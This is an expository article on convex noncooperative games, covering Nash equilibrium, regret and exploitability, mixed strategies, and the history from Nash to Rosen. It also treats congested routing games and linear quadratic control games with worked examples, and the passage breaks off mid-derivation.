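# Convex Games: Noncooperative Decision Problems with Convex Costs and Convex Constraints

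## What makes a game convex

A convex game is a mathematical model of several decision makers whose choices affect one another. Each player picks an action from a convex set and pays a cost that is convex in its own action when the other players' actions are fixed. The model belongs to noncooperative game theory, which Nash (1951) built in *Non-Cooperative Games* on the assumption that each participant acts "without collaboration or communication with any of the others". *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (2025) lists economics, engineering, supply chains and transportation science among the fields that use such games.

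Convex games include two familiar problems as special cases. With one player, a convex game is a convex optimisation problem, in which the player minimises a convex function over a convex set. With several players who each choose from a finite list of options, and who may randomise over the list, it is a normal-form game, the kind most game theory textbooks cover first.

### Players, costs and equilibrium

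A game consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a cost function for each player. Player i chooses an action xᵢ, which may be a single number or a long vector, from the action set Xᵢ. Player i's cost is fᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ), where x₋ᵢ denotes the actions of all the other players. A joint action is a list with one action for every player. Much of the literature uses payoffs, which players maximise, rather than costs, which players minimise. A cost is a payoff with the sign reversed, and all formulas below are in costs, including those from sources that use payoffs.

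Take two firms that sell the same chemical. Each can make between 0 and 6 thousand tonnes a month, production is free, and the price equals 12 − x₁ − x₂, so it falls as total output rises. Firm 1 earns x₁(12 − x₁ − x₂). Its cost is the negative of that:

f₁(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + x₁x₂ − 12x₁

Firm 2's cost has the same form with the two outputs swapped. If firm 1 knew x₂, it would set the slope of its cost, 2x₁ + x₂ − 12, to zero and produce x₁ = 6 − x₂/2. This is its best response to x₂, meaning an action that minimises its cost given what firm 2 does. Firm 1's best response is 5 when firm 2 produces 2, and 3 when firm 2 produces 6.

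The trouble is that firm 1 does not know x₂, and firm 2 is making the same calculation about firm 1. Dasgupta and Maskin (2015), in *Debreu's social equilibrium existence theorem*, describe the problem with the American car industry: General Motors must forecast Ford, Ford is forecasting General Motors, and General Motors knows it. John Nash's way out was to look for a joint action at which the forecasts confirm themselves. In a Nash equilibrium x*, every player is already playing a best response:

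fᵢ(xᵢ*, x₋ᵢ*) ≤ fᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ*) for every player i and every xᵢ in Xᵢ

The two firms are in equilibrium at x₁ = x₂ = 4, where the price is 4 and each firm earns 16. Dasgupta and Maskin give the example of a country where everyone drives on the right, so nobody wants to be the only person to switch. Everyone driving on the left is also an equilibrium, so a game can have more than one.

An equilibrium need not be good for the players. If each firm made 3 instead of 4, each would earn 18. But (3, 3) is not an equilibrium, because a firm whose rival makes 3 does best by making 4.5, which earns it 20.25. A player's regret is the cost it could save by switching to its best response while the others keep their choices fixed, so each firm's regret at (3, 3) is 20.25 − 18 = 2.25.

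Regret also measures how nearly a joint action satisfies the equilibrium condition, which matters because algorithms seldom reach an equilibrium exactly. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, which *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Non-Monotone Games over the Simplex* (2025) defines in terms of payoffs, no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone. At outputs (5, 4), firm 1 has a regret of 1 and firm 2 a regret of 0.25, so this is an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = 1. The sum of the regrets, here 1.25, is the exploitability of the joint action, and it is zero exactly when the joint action is a Nash equilibrium. A small exploitability does not prove that an exact equilibrium is nearby, because a player whose cost is nearly flat can be far from its best response and still have little regret.

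### Convex sets and convex costs

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A filled disc is convex. A ring is not, because the line between two opposite points crosses the hole. In symbols, whenever x and y belong to X,

λx + (1 − λ)y belongs to X for every 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1

A function is convex if its graph is shaped like a bowl: stretch a string between any two points of the graph, and the string never passes below it. In symbols,

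f(λx + (1 − λ)y) ≤ λf(x) + (1 − λ)f(y) for every 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1

Straight lines satisfy this with equality, so linear functions count as convex.

Convexity matters because every local minimum of a convex function on a convex set is also a global minimum. Suppose a player chooses x and some other action y, however distant, has a lower cost. The line segment from x to y lies inside the set, and by the convexity inequality the cost is below f(x) even a short way along it. So a player who cannot lower their cost by any small change cannot lower it at all.

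In *Actively Learning to Coordinate in Convex Games via Approximate Correlated Equilibrium*, Fang, Deshwal and Yu (2025) define a convex game with m players as one in which each player i has a closed convex action set Xᵢ (closed means that it contains its own boundary) and a cost fᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) that is convex in the player's own decision xᵢ for any decisions x₋ᵢ of the other players. They list shortest path problems, linear quadratic regulators and Markov decision processes as sources of such action sets, provided that each player's cost is convex in its own decision.

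Each player's cost must be convex in that player's *own* action when the other players' actions are held fixed, but it need not be convex in all the actions together. For example, f₁ = x₁·x₂ qualifies because, with x₂ fixed, it is a straight line in x₁ with slope x₂. It is not convex as a function of both variables, because it equals 0 at (0, 1) and (1, 0) but 1/4 at their midpoint, where a convex function would be at most 0. The first firm's cost contains the same term and is not jointly convex either. A cost may even oscillate in the other player's action, as x₁² + x₁·sin(x₂) does, because player 1 chooses only x₁.

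The definition requires player i's cost to be convex in xᵢ for any x₋ᵢ the other players can choose, including choices they would never want to make. Let f₁ = x₁²·x₂. If player 2 chooses from the interval [0, 1], f₁ is always convex in x₁. If player 2 may also choose −1, f₁ is concave in x₁ for that choice, so the game is no longer convex. Whether a formula gives a convex game therefore depends on the other players' action sets.

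Although each player solves a convex problem, minimizing the sum of the players' costs generally does not give an equilibrium of the game. For the two firms, the sum is (x₁ + x₂)² − 12(x₁ + x₂), which is smallest when total output is 6. A cartel would choose that total, but the equilibrium total is 8. Convexity makes each player's problem easy when the other players' choices are fixed, and the game is difficult because those choices can change too.

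Papers differ on what else they put into the definition. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* uses compact (closed and bounded) action sets and payoffs that are continuous in all players' actions. *Fast Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Monotone Games* (2025) assumes closed convex sets and costs that are continuously differentiable in the player's own action, and assumes boundedness separately. Without such assumptions, a game may have no equilibrium. For example, a player who can choose any x₁ ≥ 0 and has cost −x₁ meets the definition of Fang and colleagues, since the set is closed and convex and the cost is linear. Yet this player has no best response, because increasing x₁ always lowers the cost, so the game has no equilibrium. Compactness and continuity rule out such cases. Differentiability allows the use of slopes, as in the calculation for the firms.

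### Finite games as convex games

Many games offer each player only a few separate options, and a set of separate options is not convex. Matching pennies is the standard small example. Two players each show a coin, heads or tails. Player 1 wins one unit if the coins match, and player 2 wins one unit if they differ. In costs, with player 1's first in each cell:

| | Player 2 shows heads | Player 2 shows tails |
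|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 shows heads** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |
| **Player 1 shows tails** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |

No cell is an equilibrium, because player 2 would rather turn its coin over when the coins match, and player 1 would rather do so when they differ. The players' action sets also aren't convex, because there is no action halfway between heads and tails.

Now let each player choose a probability instead. Player 1 shows heads with probability p, and player 2, independently, with probability q. Both action sets become the interval [0, 1], which is convex. The coins differ with probability p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q and match otherwise, so player 1's expected cost works out as

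f₁(p, q) = −(2p − 1)(2q − 1)

and f₂ is the same expression without the minus sign. For fixed q, f₁ is a straight line in p, and for fixed p, f₂ is a straight line in q. Matching pennies has become a convex game.

If player 2 shows heads with probability 0.7, player 1's expected cost is −0.4(2p − 1), and the best response is p = 1, at a cost of −0.4. But if player 1 always shows heads, player 2 should always show tails, which gives player 1 a reason to switch to tails, and so on. The switching stops only at p = q = 1/2, where the expected cost is 0 for both players and neither can change it alone. The exploitability, which is the sum of the two players' regrets, is |2p − 1| + |2q − 1|. For example, at p = 0.6 and q = 0.7, player 1's cost is −0.08 and could be −0.4, while player 2's cost is 0.08 and could be −0.2. The regrets are 0.32 and 0.28, so the exploitability is 0.6.

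At q = 1/2, player 1 is indifferent between heads and tails, so every p is a best response. The equilibrium still requires p = 1/2, because player 2 could exploit any other value. Nash proved more generally that, in equilibrium, a player gives positive probability only to options that are each optimal against the others' strategies. A player who mixes must therefore be indifferent among the options in the mix.

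The construction works for any finite game. A player with k options chooses k probabilities that add up to 1. The set of all such lists is a simplex, which is a line segment for two options, a triangle for three, and a tetrahedron for four. Its corners are the original options, called pure strategies, and its other points are mixed strategies. The expected cost is a sum over all combinations of options, where each term is a fixed cost multiplied by one probability from every player. This sum is linear in each player's list when the other lists stay fixed. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, called such sums "polylinear forms"; they are now called multilinear. So a mixed equilibrium of the finite game is an ordinary equilibrium of the convex game, in which each player picks one point of its simplex without randomizing further.

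### The name and its history

The survey *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (Facchinei and Kanzow, 2007) traces the idea of equilibrium to Cournot's work on markets with a few large sellers, such as the two chemical firms, and to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of two-person games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. It credits the formal equilibrium problem to Nash's papers of 1950 and 1951. Nash's players had finitely many options and could randomise, so each chose from a simplex of probabilities. In *A social equilibrium existence theorem* (1952), the economist Gérard Debreu replaced the simplex with general convex sets and let each player's available actions depend on what the others do, which comes up again with shared constraints. As Dasgupta and Maskin point out, Nash's games met the conditions on sets and payoffs automatically, since a simplex is compact and convex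 and expected payoffs are continuous and linear in a player's own probabilities. Debreu's theorem prepared the ground for the 1954 proof by Kenneth Arrow and Debreu that a competitive economy has an equilibrium.

Debreu's conditions were looser than convexity. In terms of costs, he required only that the cost at any point on the line segment between two actions be no higher than the cost at the worse of the two. The square root of |x| meets this condition but is not convex, because it is concave on each side of its minimum at 0. If existence were the only concern, convex costs would not be necessary.

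The class got its own name from Rosen (1965). *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* examines when the equilibrium is unique and whether players who adjust their strategies gradually will reach it. Rosen worked with payoffs that are concave in the player's own action. Flipping the sign of such a payoff gives a convex cost, so a concave game and a convex game are the same thing. Recent papers treat the two names as interchangeable. For example, *Existence of Solutions for Non-monotone Variational Inequalities and Implications for Games* (2025) credits Rosen with the convex game while stating it in costs. A paper on *the generalized Nash game proposed by Rosen* later deduced Rosen's existence result from Arrow and Debreu's, so the newer part of Rosen's contribution is the work on uniqueness and the adjustment process.

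Computer scientists who study learning in games often use "convex game" more narrowly. *No-Regret Learning in Convex Games* (Gordon, Greenwald and Marks, 2008) and *Efficient Learning and Computation of Linear Correlated Equilibrium in General Convex Games* (Daskalakis, Farina and colleagues, 2024) both require compact convex action sets and multilinear payoffs. Multilinear means that each player's payoff is linear in their own action when the other players' actions are fixed, as in matching pennies. This class is still large. Daskalakis and colleagues include routing games, games in which players hold private information, and games that unfold as a tree of moves, such as poker. They also mention competition between firms, though the two firms above fall outside the class because of the term x₁². Below, *multilinear game* means this narrower class, and *convex game* means the broader one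 of Fang and colleagues.

When a player randomises, the expected value of a multilinear cost depends only on the player's average action, whereas a curved convex cost is higher on average than it would be at the average action. If firm 2 makes 4 and firm 1 makes 6 with probability 2/3 and nothing with probability 1/3, firm 1's average output is 4, but its expected profit is 8 rather than the 16 it would earn by always making 4. When costs are multilinear, Gordon and colleagues can move between a game whose action sets have finitely many corners and the finite "corner game", in which players may choose only those corners. The corner game for matching pennies is the original game of choosing heads or tails. For the firms, the corner game would allow only outputs of 0 and 6, so the equilibrium at 4 would disappear.

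A player who learns from repeated play can replace each convex cost with a linear one, its tangent at the action the player took. The convex cost lies on or above this tangent, so switching to any other action saves at most what the tangent predicts. If the player's regret is small on the tangents, it is therefore also small on the true costs. Gordon and colleagues use this step to reduce convex losses to linear ones.

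"Convex game" has a separate meaning in cooperative game theory, where players can form coalitions and divide the proceeds. A cooperative game assigns a worth v(S) to every coalition S. Shapley's *Notes on N-Person Games VII* (1965) and *Cores of Convex Games* (1971) call such a game convex when a player's contribution to a coalition never shrinks as the coalition grows. Formally, v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) for all coalitions S and T. For example, if one person alone can earn 1, any two together 4 and all three 9, the game is convex because a newcomer adds 3 to a single person and 5 to a pair. If each person receives 3, no person or pair can do better by leaving, so this division is in what cooperative theorists call the core. The players in these games have no action sets or individual cost functions, and theorems about the core do not carry over to the games of Rosen or of Fang and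 colleagues. A reader can usually tell which meaning a paper uses by whether its abstract mentions coalitions.

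## Shortest paths and network flows as convex games

A driver's set of separate routes is not convex, and neither is the set of heads and tails in matching pennies. We made matching pennies convex by letting each player choose probabilities. A road network also allows a second method, in which each player chooses how much traffic to send along each road. The two methods are equivalent for one traveller on empty roads, but on congested roads they give different games with different equilibria.

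### From a list of routes to a flow polytope

A network consists of nodes, such as road junctions, and directed links between them. Each link runs from one node, its tail, to another, its head. A player wants to move a demand ρ from an origin to a destination, and its action x lists the flow it puts on every link. No flow may be negative. At each node, the flow that leaves minus the flow that arrives must equal ρ at the origin, −ρ at the destination and 0 everywhere else. With the notation that Fang and colleagues use, the conditions are

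Ex = s, x ≥ 0

The node-link incidence matrix E has a row for each node and a column for each link, with 1 where the node is the link's tail, −1 where it is the head and 0 otherwise. The demand vector s is ρ at the origin, −ρ at the destination and 0 at every other node. If x lists the flow on each link and c the cost per unit of flow, the shortest path problem is the linear program of minimising c·x subject to Ex = s and x ≥ 0.

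A network has three nodes, o, m and d. Link 1 runs from o to m and takes 1 hour, link 2 runs from m to d and takes 1 hour, and link 3 runs directly from o to d and takes 3 hours. One unit of traffic must get from o to d.

| Node | Link 1 (o to m) | Link 2 (m to d) | Link 3 (o to d) | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **o** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **m** | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **d** | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The rows add up to zero, so any one equation follows from the other two. The blogger danjcalderone drops the destination's row for this reason in *Shortest Path LP*. The solutions are the flows (w, w, 1 − w), where w is the share that goes through m and lies between 0 and 1. The cost is 2w + 3(1 − w) = 3 − w, which is smallest at w = 1, so the whole unit takes the two short links.

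The set of flows that meet the conditions is the flow polytope. In the example it is a line segment whose two ends are the two routes. In general, without capacities, the corners of the flow polytope are the paths from origin to destination, each carrying the whole demand. A corner is a point that does not lie midway between two other points of the set. If a flow uses two different paths, moving a little traffic from the first to the second gives one feasible flow, and moving the same amount from the second to the first instead gives another. The original flow lies midway between them, so it is not a corner. Likewise, a flow that contains a loop is not a corner, because it lies midway between the flows obtained by adding and removing a little flow around the loop. Every corner is therefore a single path. A linear cost that has a minimum reaches it at some corner, so the linear program finds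 a shortest path. The lecture notes for the University of Washington's *CSE 421 Introduction to Algorithms* give the other half of the argument, that an optimal flow that is not a single path must be a combination of equally short paths.

Dijkstra's algorithm finds a route for one car much faster than this linear program, as danjcalderone points out. The linear program is useful here because it turns the list of routes into a convex set with a short description. For example, suppose a road has 20 stretches and each offers a choice of two lanes. There are 2²⁰ routes, more than a million, but only 40 links, so the program has only 40 variables.

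If we add a link 4 from m back to o, the network contains a directed loop, and the feasible flows become (w + v, w, 1 − w, v), where v is the traffic circling between o and m. The conditions put no upper limit on v, so the set of feasible flows is now unbounded. If the loop has a positive cost, the player sets v = 0. If it has a negative cost, for example because someone pays the player to use link 4, each extra lap lowers the total cost, so there is no best action. Similarly, no shortest path exists if some path to the destination contains a loop of negative length (Bilkent University course notes, 2020).

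Capacities bound the set, but they also create new corners. If link 1 can carry only half a unit, w cannot exceed 1/2, and the cheapest flow sends half the traffic each way at a cost of 2.5. This flow is a corner but not a path. If demands and capacities are whole numbers, the corners are too, because the incidence matrix is totally unimodular. According to notes from Brown University, this means that every square submatrix has determinant 0, 1 or −1. A corner solves a square system of equations, so by Cramer's rule its coordinates are fractions whose denominator is one of these determinants and is not 0. Even whole-number corners need not be simple paths. If every link has capacity 1 and link 4 costs −3, the best flow goes from o to m, back to o, and on to d by link 3, for a total cost of 1, although the cheapest path without a loop costs 2.

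Fang and colleagues also put an upper limit on the player's total travel time at nominal speeds. This limit is a linear inequality, so the set stays convex, but it can cut through an edge of the set and exclude the path at one end. In the example, a limit of 2.5 hours forces w to be at least 1/2. At w = 1/2 the flow meets the limit even though half of the traffic travels for 3 hours, because the limit applies only to the average.

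### Several players and the cost of congestion

Now let several players route traffic through one network, each with its own origin, destination and demand. Each player's action set is its own flow polytope. If the link times were constant, the players could ignore one another and each would solve a separate shortest path problem. The interaction comes from congestion. Write zₐ for the total flow of all players on link a and ℓₐ(zₐ) for the time the link then takes. Player i's cost is its own flow on each link multiplied by that link's time:

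fᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) = Σₐ xᵢ,ₐ ℓₐ(zₐ)

*Competitive Routing in Multiuser Communication Networks* (Orda, Rom and Shimkin, 1993) studies this game for users who share communication links. In *The Impact of Oligopolistic Competition in Networks* (Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses, 2009), the players are freight companies, and a link may be a sea route through the Panama Canal or a truck leased from San Francisco to Denver. Links can also be periods of the day over which a consumer spreads its energy use, as in *Routing Game on Parallel Networks* (2018).

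Traffic models usually take the link time from a formula of the US Bureau of Public Roads, known as the BPR formula:

ℓ(z) = T(1 + 0.15(z/b)⁴)

Here T is the travel time on an empty link and b is the link's nominal volume. A trip takes 15% longer than on an empty link at the nominal volume, and 3.4 times as long at twice that volume. Fang and colleagues call 0.15 and 4 typical values but allow others.

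To have a convex game, each player's cost must be convex in its own flow. Fix a link, let q be the player's own flow on it and r the flow of everyone else. The player's cost on the link is φ(q) = q·T(1 + 0.15((q + r)/b)⁴). Differentiating once gives

φ′(q) = T + (0.15T/b⁴)[(q + r)⁴ + 4q(q + r)³]

and differentiating again gives

φ″(q) = (0.15T/b⁴)[8(q + r)³ + 12q(q + r)²] = (0.6T/b⁴)(q + r)²(5q + 2r)

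Flows cannot be negative, so φ″ is never negative and φ is convex. The player's whole cost is a sum of such terms, one for each link, so it is convex too. The proof depends on the condition x ≥ 0, because the cost is a polynomial of degree 5 in q, and on an otherwise empty link it is concave for q < 0.

For a general link time ℓ, the second derivative is 2ℓ′(z) + qℓ″(z), where z = q + r. It is nonnegative whenever ℓ is increasing and convex. *Uniqueness, Proximity, and Scaling in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games* (Harks, 2026) reaches the same result with first derivatives only: in φ′(q) = ℓ(q + r) + qℓ′(q + r), the first term strictly increases with q and the second does not decrease. *Monotonicity, Uniqueness and Frank-Wolfe Dynamics in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games* (Harks, 2026) requires only that ℓ is nondecreasing and zℓ(z) is convex. This is enough because a player's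 own flow never exceeds the total, so where ℓ″ is negative, qℓ″(z) ≥ zℓ″(z) and the player's second derivative is at least that of zℓ(z). The concave time log(1 + z) therefore qualifies, but 1 − e⁻ᶻ does not. Its second derivative for the player is e⁻ᶻ(2 − q), which is negative once the player has more than 2 units on the link. Congestion on such a link levels off so quickly that a large player may gain by concentrating its traffic there, and local improvements are no longer guaranteed to lead to its best response.

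In the sets of Fang and colleagues, a capacity limits each player's own flow. A limit on the combined flow would make each player's options depend on what the others do, and the game would need the shared constraints covered in a later section. Orda and colleagues avoid this by putting the capacity into the cost. Their link time for a queue with capacity C grows without bound as the total flow approaches C, and a player who uses a link loaded beyond its capacity has an infinite cost. They also assume that whenever some costs are infinite, at least one player with an infinite cost can make its own cost finite by rerouting. On parallel links, this means that the total capacity exceeds the total demand.

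Orda and colleagues observe that under these conditions the routing game is a convex game in Rosen's sense, so it has an equilibrium. On general networks it may have several, and Bhaskar and Lolakapuri (2018) prove in *Equilibrium Computation in Atomic Splittable Routing Games with Convex Cost Functions* that computing one can be hard. Both topics have their own sections below. To test their method for recommending actions to players, Fang and colleagues use a game of this kind on a benchmark road network of Sioux Falls with 24 nodes and 76 links.

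### Two players on two links

The smallest interesting case has two links from a common origin to a common destination. Link A takes as many hours as there are units of flow on it, and link B always takes 2 hours. Each of two players must send one unit. Suppose first that a player can split its unit. If player 1 puts x on A and player 2 puts y on A, player 1's cost is

f₁(x, y) = x(x + y) + 2(1 − x)

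The slope of player 1's cost in x is 2x + y − 2. Setting it to zero gives player 1's best response, x = 1 − y/2. By symmetry, player 2's best response is y = 1 − x/2. The only solution to both equations is x = y = 2/3. Link A then carries 4/3 and takes 4/3 hours to cross, and each player's cost is (2/3)(4/3) + (1/3)·2 = 14/9.

Each player leaves a third of its traffic on B, which takes 2 hours, even though A takes only 1 hour and 20 minutes. Moving a small amount to A would save 2/3 of an hour per unit moved, but it would also slow the 2/3 of a unit that the player already has on A, which adds exactly as much delay. Cominetti and colleagues show that, in general, a player at an equilibrium compares links by the modified cost ℓₐ(zₐ) + xᵢ,ₐℓₐ′(zₐ), in which the second term is the effect of the player's own traffic on itself. Here the modified cost is 4/3 + 2/3 = 2 on A and 2 on B.

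The rule leaves out the effect of a player's traffic on the other player. If one planner controlled both units and put z on A, the total cost would be z² + 2(2 − z), which has its minimum of 3 at z = 1. The total cost in equilibrium is 28/9, or about 3.11. As with the two firms, the joint optimum is not an equilibrium. If each player puts half a unit on A, each has a cost of 3/2, but player 1 can reduce its cost to 23/16 by moving to its best response of 3/4. Selfish play raises the total cost by less than 4% here. Cominetti and colleagues prove that with two players and link times of the form az + b, the increase is at most one sixth of the minimum total cost.

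### Splitting a flow and choosing a path at random

Suppose now that a player cannot split its unit. Cominetti and colleagues mention that some freight companies insist on a single route for each shipment to reduce the risk of losing part of it. The player can still randomise, as in matching pennies. Player 1 sends its unit over A with probability p, and player 2 independently does so with probability q, so each still chooses a number between 0 and 1.

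If player 1 takes A, its trip lasts 1 hour when player 2 is on B and 2 hours when player 2 is on A too, so the expected time is 1 + q. If it takes B, the trip lasts 2 hours. Its expected cost is therefore

f₁(p, q) = p(1 + q) + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p(1 − q)

When q < 1, player 1 strictly prefers A, so its best response is p = 1. When q = 1, A and B both take 2 hours and every p is a best response. The same holds for player 2, so the equilibria are the infinitely many pairs (p, q) in which at least one player always takes A. If player 1 takes A and player 2 takes B, they spend 1 and 2 hours, and the total of 3 is the joint optimum. If both take A, each spends 2 hours and the total is 4. The splittable game's only equilibrium, p = q = 2/3, is not an equilibrium here, because each player would spend 16/9 hours on average and could reduce that to 5/3 by always taking A.

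The difference comes from the first term of the cost functions, which are x² + xy − 2x + 2 for the splitting player and p + pq − 2p + 2 for the randomising player. A player who puts two thirds of a unit on A slows that traffic by two thirds of an hour, so its own congestion adds (2/3)² = 4/9 to its cost. A player who sends a whole unit with probability 2/3 is slowed by a full hour each time it uses A, which adds 2/3 to its expected cost. In general, the expected cost of randomising is p(1 − p) higher than the cost of splitting in the same proportions, and this excess is the variance of the player's flow on A.

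Between these two games lies a player with many small units. Think of a navigation app that guides n drivers, each carrying 1/n of its demand, and sends each of them over A independently with probability x. The variance of its flow on A is then x(1 − x)/n, so the app's cost is

x² + xy − 2x + 2 + x(1 − x)/n

With one driver this is the randomised game, and as n grows the last term disappears. If two such apps have ten drivers each, the equilibrium probability is 19/28, or about 0.68, which is close to 2/3. An app can also remove the last term by fixing how many drivers go over A and choosing at random only which ones. The flow on the link is then fixed, although each driver's path is still random. Cominetti and colleagues describe something similar when they model route guidance services as players. Some clients get a long route, but because the service assigns routes at random, each client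 can expect a good travel time on average. *Competitive routing of traffic flows by navigation providers* (Zakharov and Krylatov, 2016) proves that competing providers of this kind have a unique equilibrium on parallel routes with the BPR formula.

A player can interpret a fractional flow as a random path when its cost is linear in its own flow, because the expected cost then depends only on the average flow. This holds in the one-player shortest path problem, where danjcalderone interprets a fractional value as the probability of using a link. It also holds when other players' traffic slows the player but its own does not. If the other players randomise as well, the link times must also be linear in their flows, which makes the game multilinear. The interpretation fails under the BPR formula, where delay grows with the fourth power of flow, so a rival who sends either nothing or a whole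 convoy causes more delay on average than one who always sends the average amount. The interpretation is approximately right when the demand consists of many small units, and exactly right when the player fixes how many units take each path and chooses at random which ones.

Treating a split flow as a random choice of route fails when the whole demand travels together and slows itself. Constraints can also make it fail, even if the cost is linear. In the three-link network with a capacity of half a unit on link 1, the best flow sent half the traffic each way. A single indivisible truck that chose between the two routes by tossing a coin would exceed that capacity every time it went through m.

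Even where the reading is valid, link flows do not always determine the probabilities of whole routes. Correa and Stier-Moses (2010), in *Wardrop Equilibria*, note that different route flows can produce the same link flows. If a road has two successive stretches with two lanes each, and each lane carries half the traffic, the drivers may all stay in their lane or all change lanes between the stretches. The player's cost is the same in both cases because it is a sum over links.

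### Routing with very many small drivers

The oldest model of congested routing has no large players. Wardrop (1952), quoted by Correa and Stier-Moses, assumed that at equilibrium the journey times on all the routes in use are equal and less than what a single vehicle would experience on any unused route. Each driver is too small a part of the traffic to noticeably affect any link's time by changing route. The driver therefore compares the link times ℓₐ(zₐ) alone, without the term a freight company would add for the congestion its own traffic causes.

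In the two-link network, let the two units of traffic consist of such drivers. As long as fewer than 2 units are on A, A is faster than B, so drivers switch to it until everyone is on A and the trip takes 2 hours, the same as on B. The total cost is 4, against 3 at the joint optimum. Link B goes unused, although moving half of the drivers to it would leave them no worse off and halve the time of those who stayed on A. The resulting ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost, 4/3, is the worst possible when link times have the form az + b with nonnegative coefficients, by a theorem of Roughgarden and Tardos that Correa and Stier-Moses prove in a few lines. There is no such limit for steeper link times. If one link always takes 1 hour and another takes zⁿ hours, a single unit of drivers will all take the second link and spend 1 hour each. When n is large enough, a planner could make the total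 time as small as desired by sending a small part of the traffic over the first link.

When n players each control an equal share of the demand of 2 and can split their flow, the equilibrium flow on link A lies between the planner's and the drivers'. Each player's slope condition is z + z/n = 2, so link A carries z = 2n/(n + 1).

| Players | Flow on A | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 3.11 |
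| 3 | 1.5 | 3.25 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.67 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 3.96 |
| Infinitely many small drivers | 2 | 4 |

As the players become smaller, each has less traffic of its own to slow down, so the term for own congestion shrinks, and so does the difference between splitting and randomising. For a player with demand D, the extra cost of randomising on link A is D²p(1 − p), which becomes negligible even relative to D. A small driver who takes each of two equally fast routes half of the time has almost the same cost as one who could send half a car down each. Haurie and Marcotte proved that the Nash equilibrium converges to the Wardrop equilibrium for general networks, under suitable assumptions, in *On the Relationship Between Nash-Cournot and Wardrop Equilibria* (1983).

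Cominetti and colleagues show why the steps in the table are so regular. When n players have the same origin, destination and demand, the total flow in equilibrium minimises a weighted average of two functions. The first, with weight 1/n, is the total cost, which a planner would minimise. The second, with weight 1 − 1/n, is the sum over links of the area under the link time curve from 0 to zₐ, which small drivers minimise in equilibrium. Adding players shifts weight from the first function to the second, so the total cost never falls.

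This pattern can fail when players differ. In an example of Cominetti and colleagues, player 1 has 2 units to send and can use link 1 or link 2, and player 2 has 3 units and can use link 2 or link 3. The link times are z, z and 2z. Small drivers would put 2, 2 and 1 units on the three links, so every trip would take 2 hours and the total travel time would be 10 hours. This is also the joint optimum. The two large players put about 1.48, 2.43 and 1.09 units on the links, which raises the total to about 10.47 hours. Each player bears all of the congestion it causes on its private link but shares the congestion on link 2 with its rival, so both send too much traffic there.

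## Linear quadratic regulators as convex games

In the routing games, each player's flows had to satisfy one linear equation per node, which made the action sets convex. A car, a battery or a heated building also satisfies linear equations, one per time step, if its next state depends linearly on its current state and the controller's action. The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) is the standard problem of steering such a system while keeping a quadratic cost low. With several controllers, it becomes a linear quadratic game, which is convex when the players choose their controls in advance but usually not when they choose rules for reacting to the state.

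### One controller

The state xₜ is a list of numbers that describes the system at time t, such as a car's position and speed. The controller chooses a control uₜ, and the next state is

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ

The matrix A describes how the state develops when the controller does nothing, and B describes the effect of the control. Starting from a known state x₀, the controller minimises the sum over T steps of

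xₜ₊₁ᵀQxₜ₊₁ + uₜᵀRuₜ

The first term penalises states far from zero, the target state, and the second penalises control effort. The state weight Q is positive semidefinite, meaning xᵀQx is never negative. The control weight R is positive definite, meaning uᵀRu is positive unless u is zero.

Because the equations of motion are linear, any weighted average of two trajectories from the same starting state is also a trajectory. The feasible trajectories therefore form a convex set, and the cost is a convex quadratic function on it. For example, let A = B = 1 and x₀ = 1. The controls −1 and 0 produce the states x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0, and the controls 0 and −1 produce x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The averaged controls, −1/2 and −1/2, produce x₁ = 1/2 and x₂ = 0, which are the averages of the states.

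An open-loop strategy is a control sequence fixed in advance. A feedback strategy is a rule that maps the current state to a control, such as uₜ = −Kxₜ, where the matrix K is the gain. For a single controller without random disturbances, the best open-loop and feedback strategies produce the same controls, because the controller can compute every later state at the start. With several controllers, the two kinds of strategy can produce different controls.

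### Players with their own dynamics

Chiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *To What Extent do Open-loop and Feedback Nash Equilibria Diverge*, study games in which each player controls only its own state but has a cost that depends on every player's state. Their motivating applications are autonomous driving and robot teams. Player i's state follows xᵢ,ₜ₊₁ = Aᵢxᵢ,ₜ + Bᵢuᵢ,ₜ, and its cost contains the term xᵀQᵢx, where x lists the states of all players.

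With open-loop strategies, player i's action is its own trajectory of states and controls. The set of feasible trajectories is convex, and the other players cannot change it. The cost is convex in the player's own trajectory if the block of Qᵢ for its own state is positive semidefinite, even if Qᵢ as a whole is not. For example, x₁² − 10x₁x₂ − x₂² is convex in x₁ for every x₂. A cost that rewards distance from the other player, such as −(x₁ − x₂)², is concave in x₁, which is one reason collision avoidance needs separate treatment.

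### Players who push the same state

Several players may instead act on one system, as when several generators affect the frequency of one power grid:

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + B₁u₁,ₜ + … + B_Nu_N,ₜ

A player cannot now choose the states along with its controls, because the other players' controls help to determine them. The remedy is to eliminate the states. The first state is x₁ = Ax₀ + ΣBᵢuᵢ,₀, the next is x₂ = A²x₀ + ΣABᵢuᵢ,₀ + ΣBᵢuᵢ,₁, and so on. If X stacks all the states and Uᵢ stacks all of player i's controls, then

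X = c + G₁U₁ + … + G_NU_N

where c is the path the system would take without any control and Gᵢ collects the effects of player i's controls on every later state. Player i's cost becomes XᵀQ̄ᵢX + UᵢᵀR̄ᵢUᵢ, where Q̄ᵢ and R̄ᵢ contain its weights for all time steps. Its second derivative with respect to Uᵢ is

2(GᵢᵀQ̄ᵢGᵢ + R̄ᵢ)

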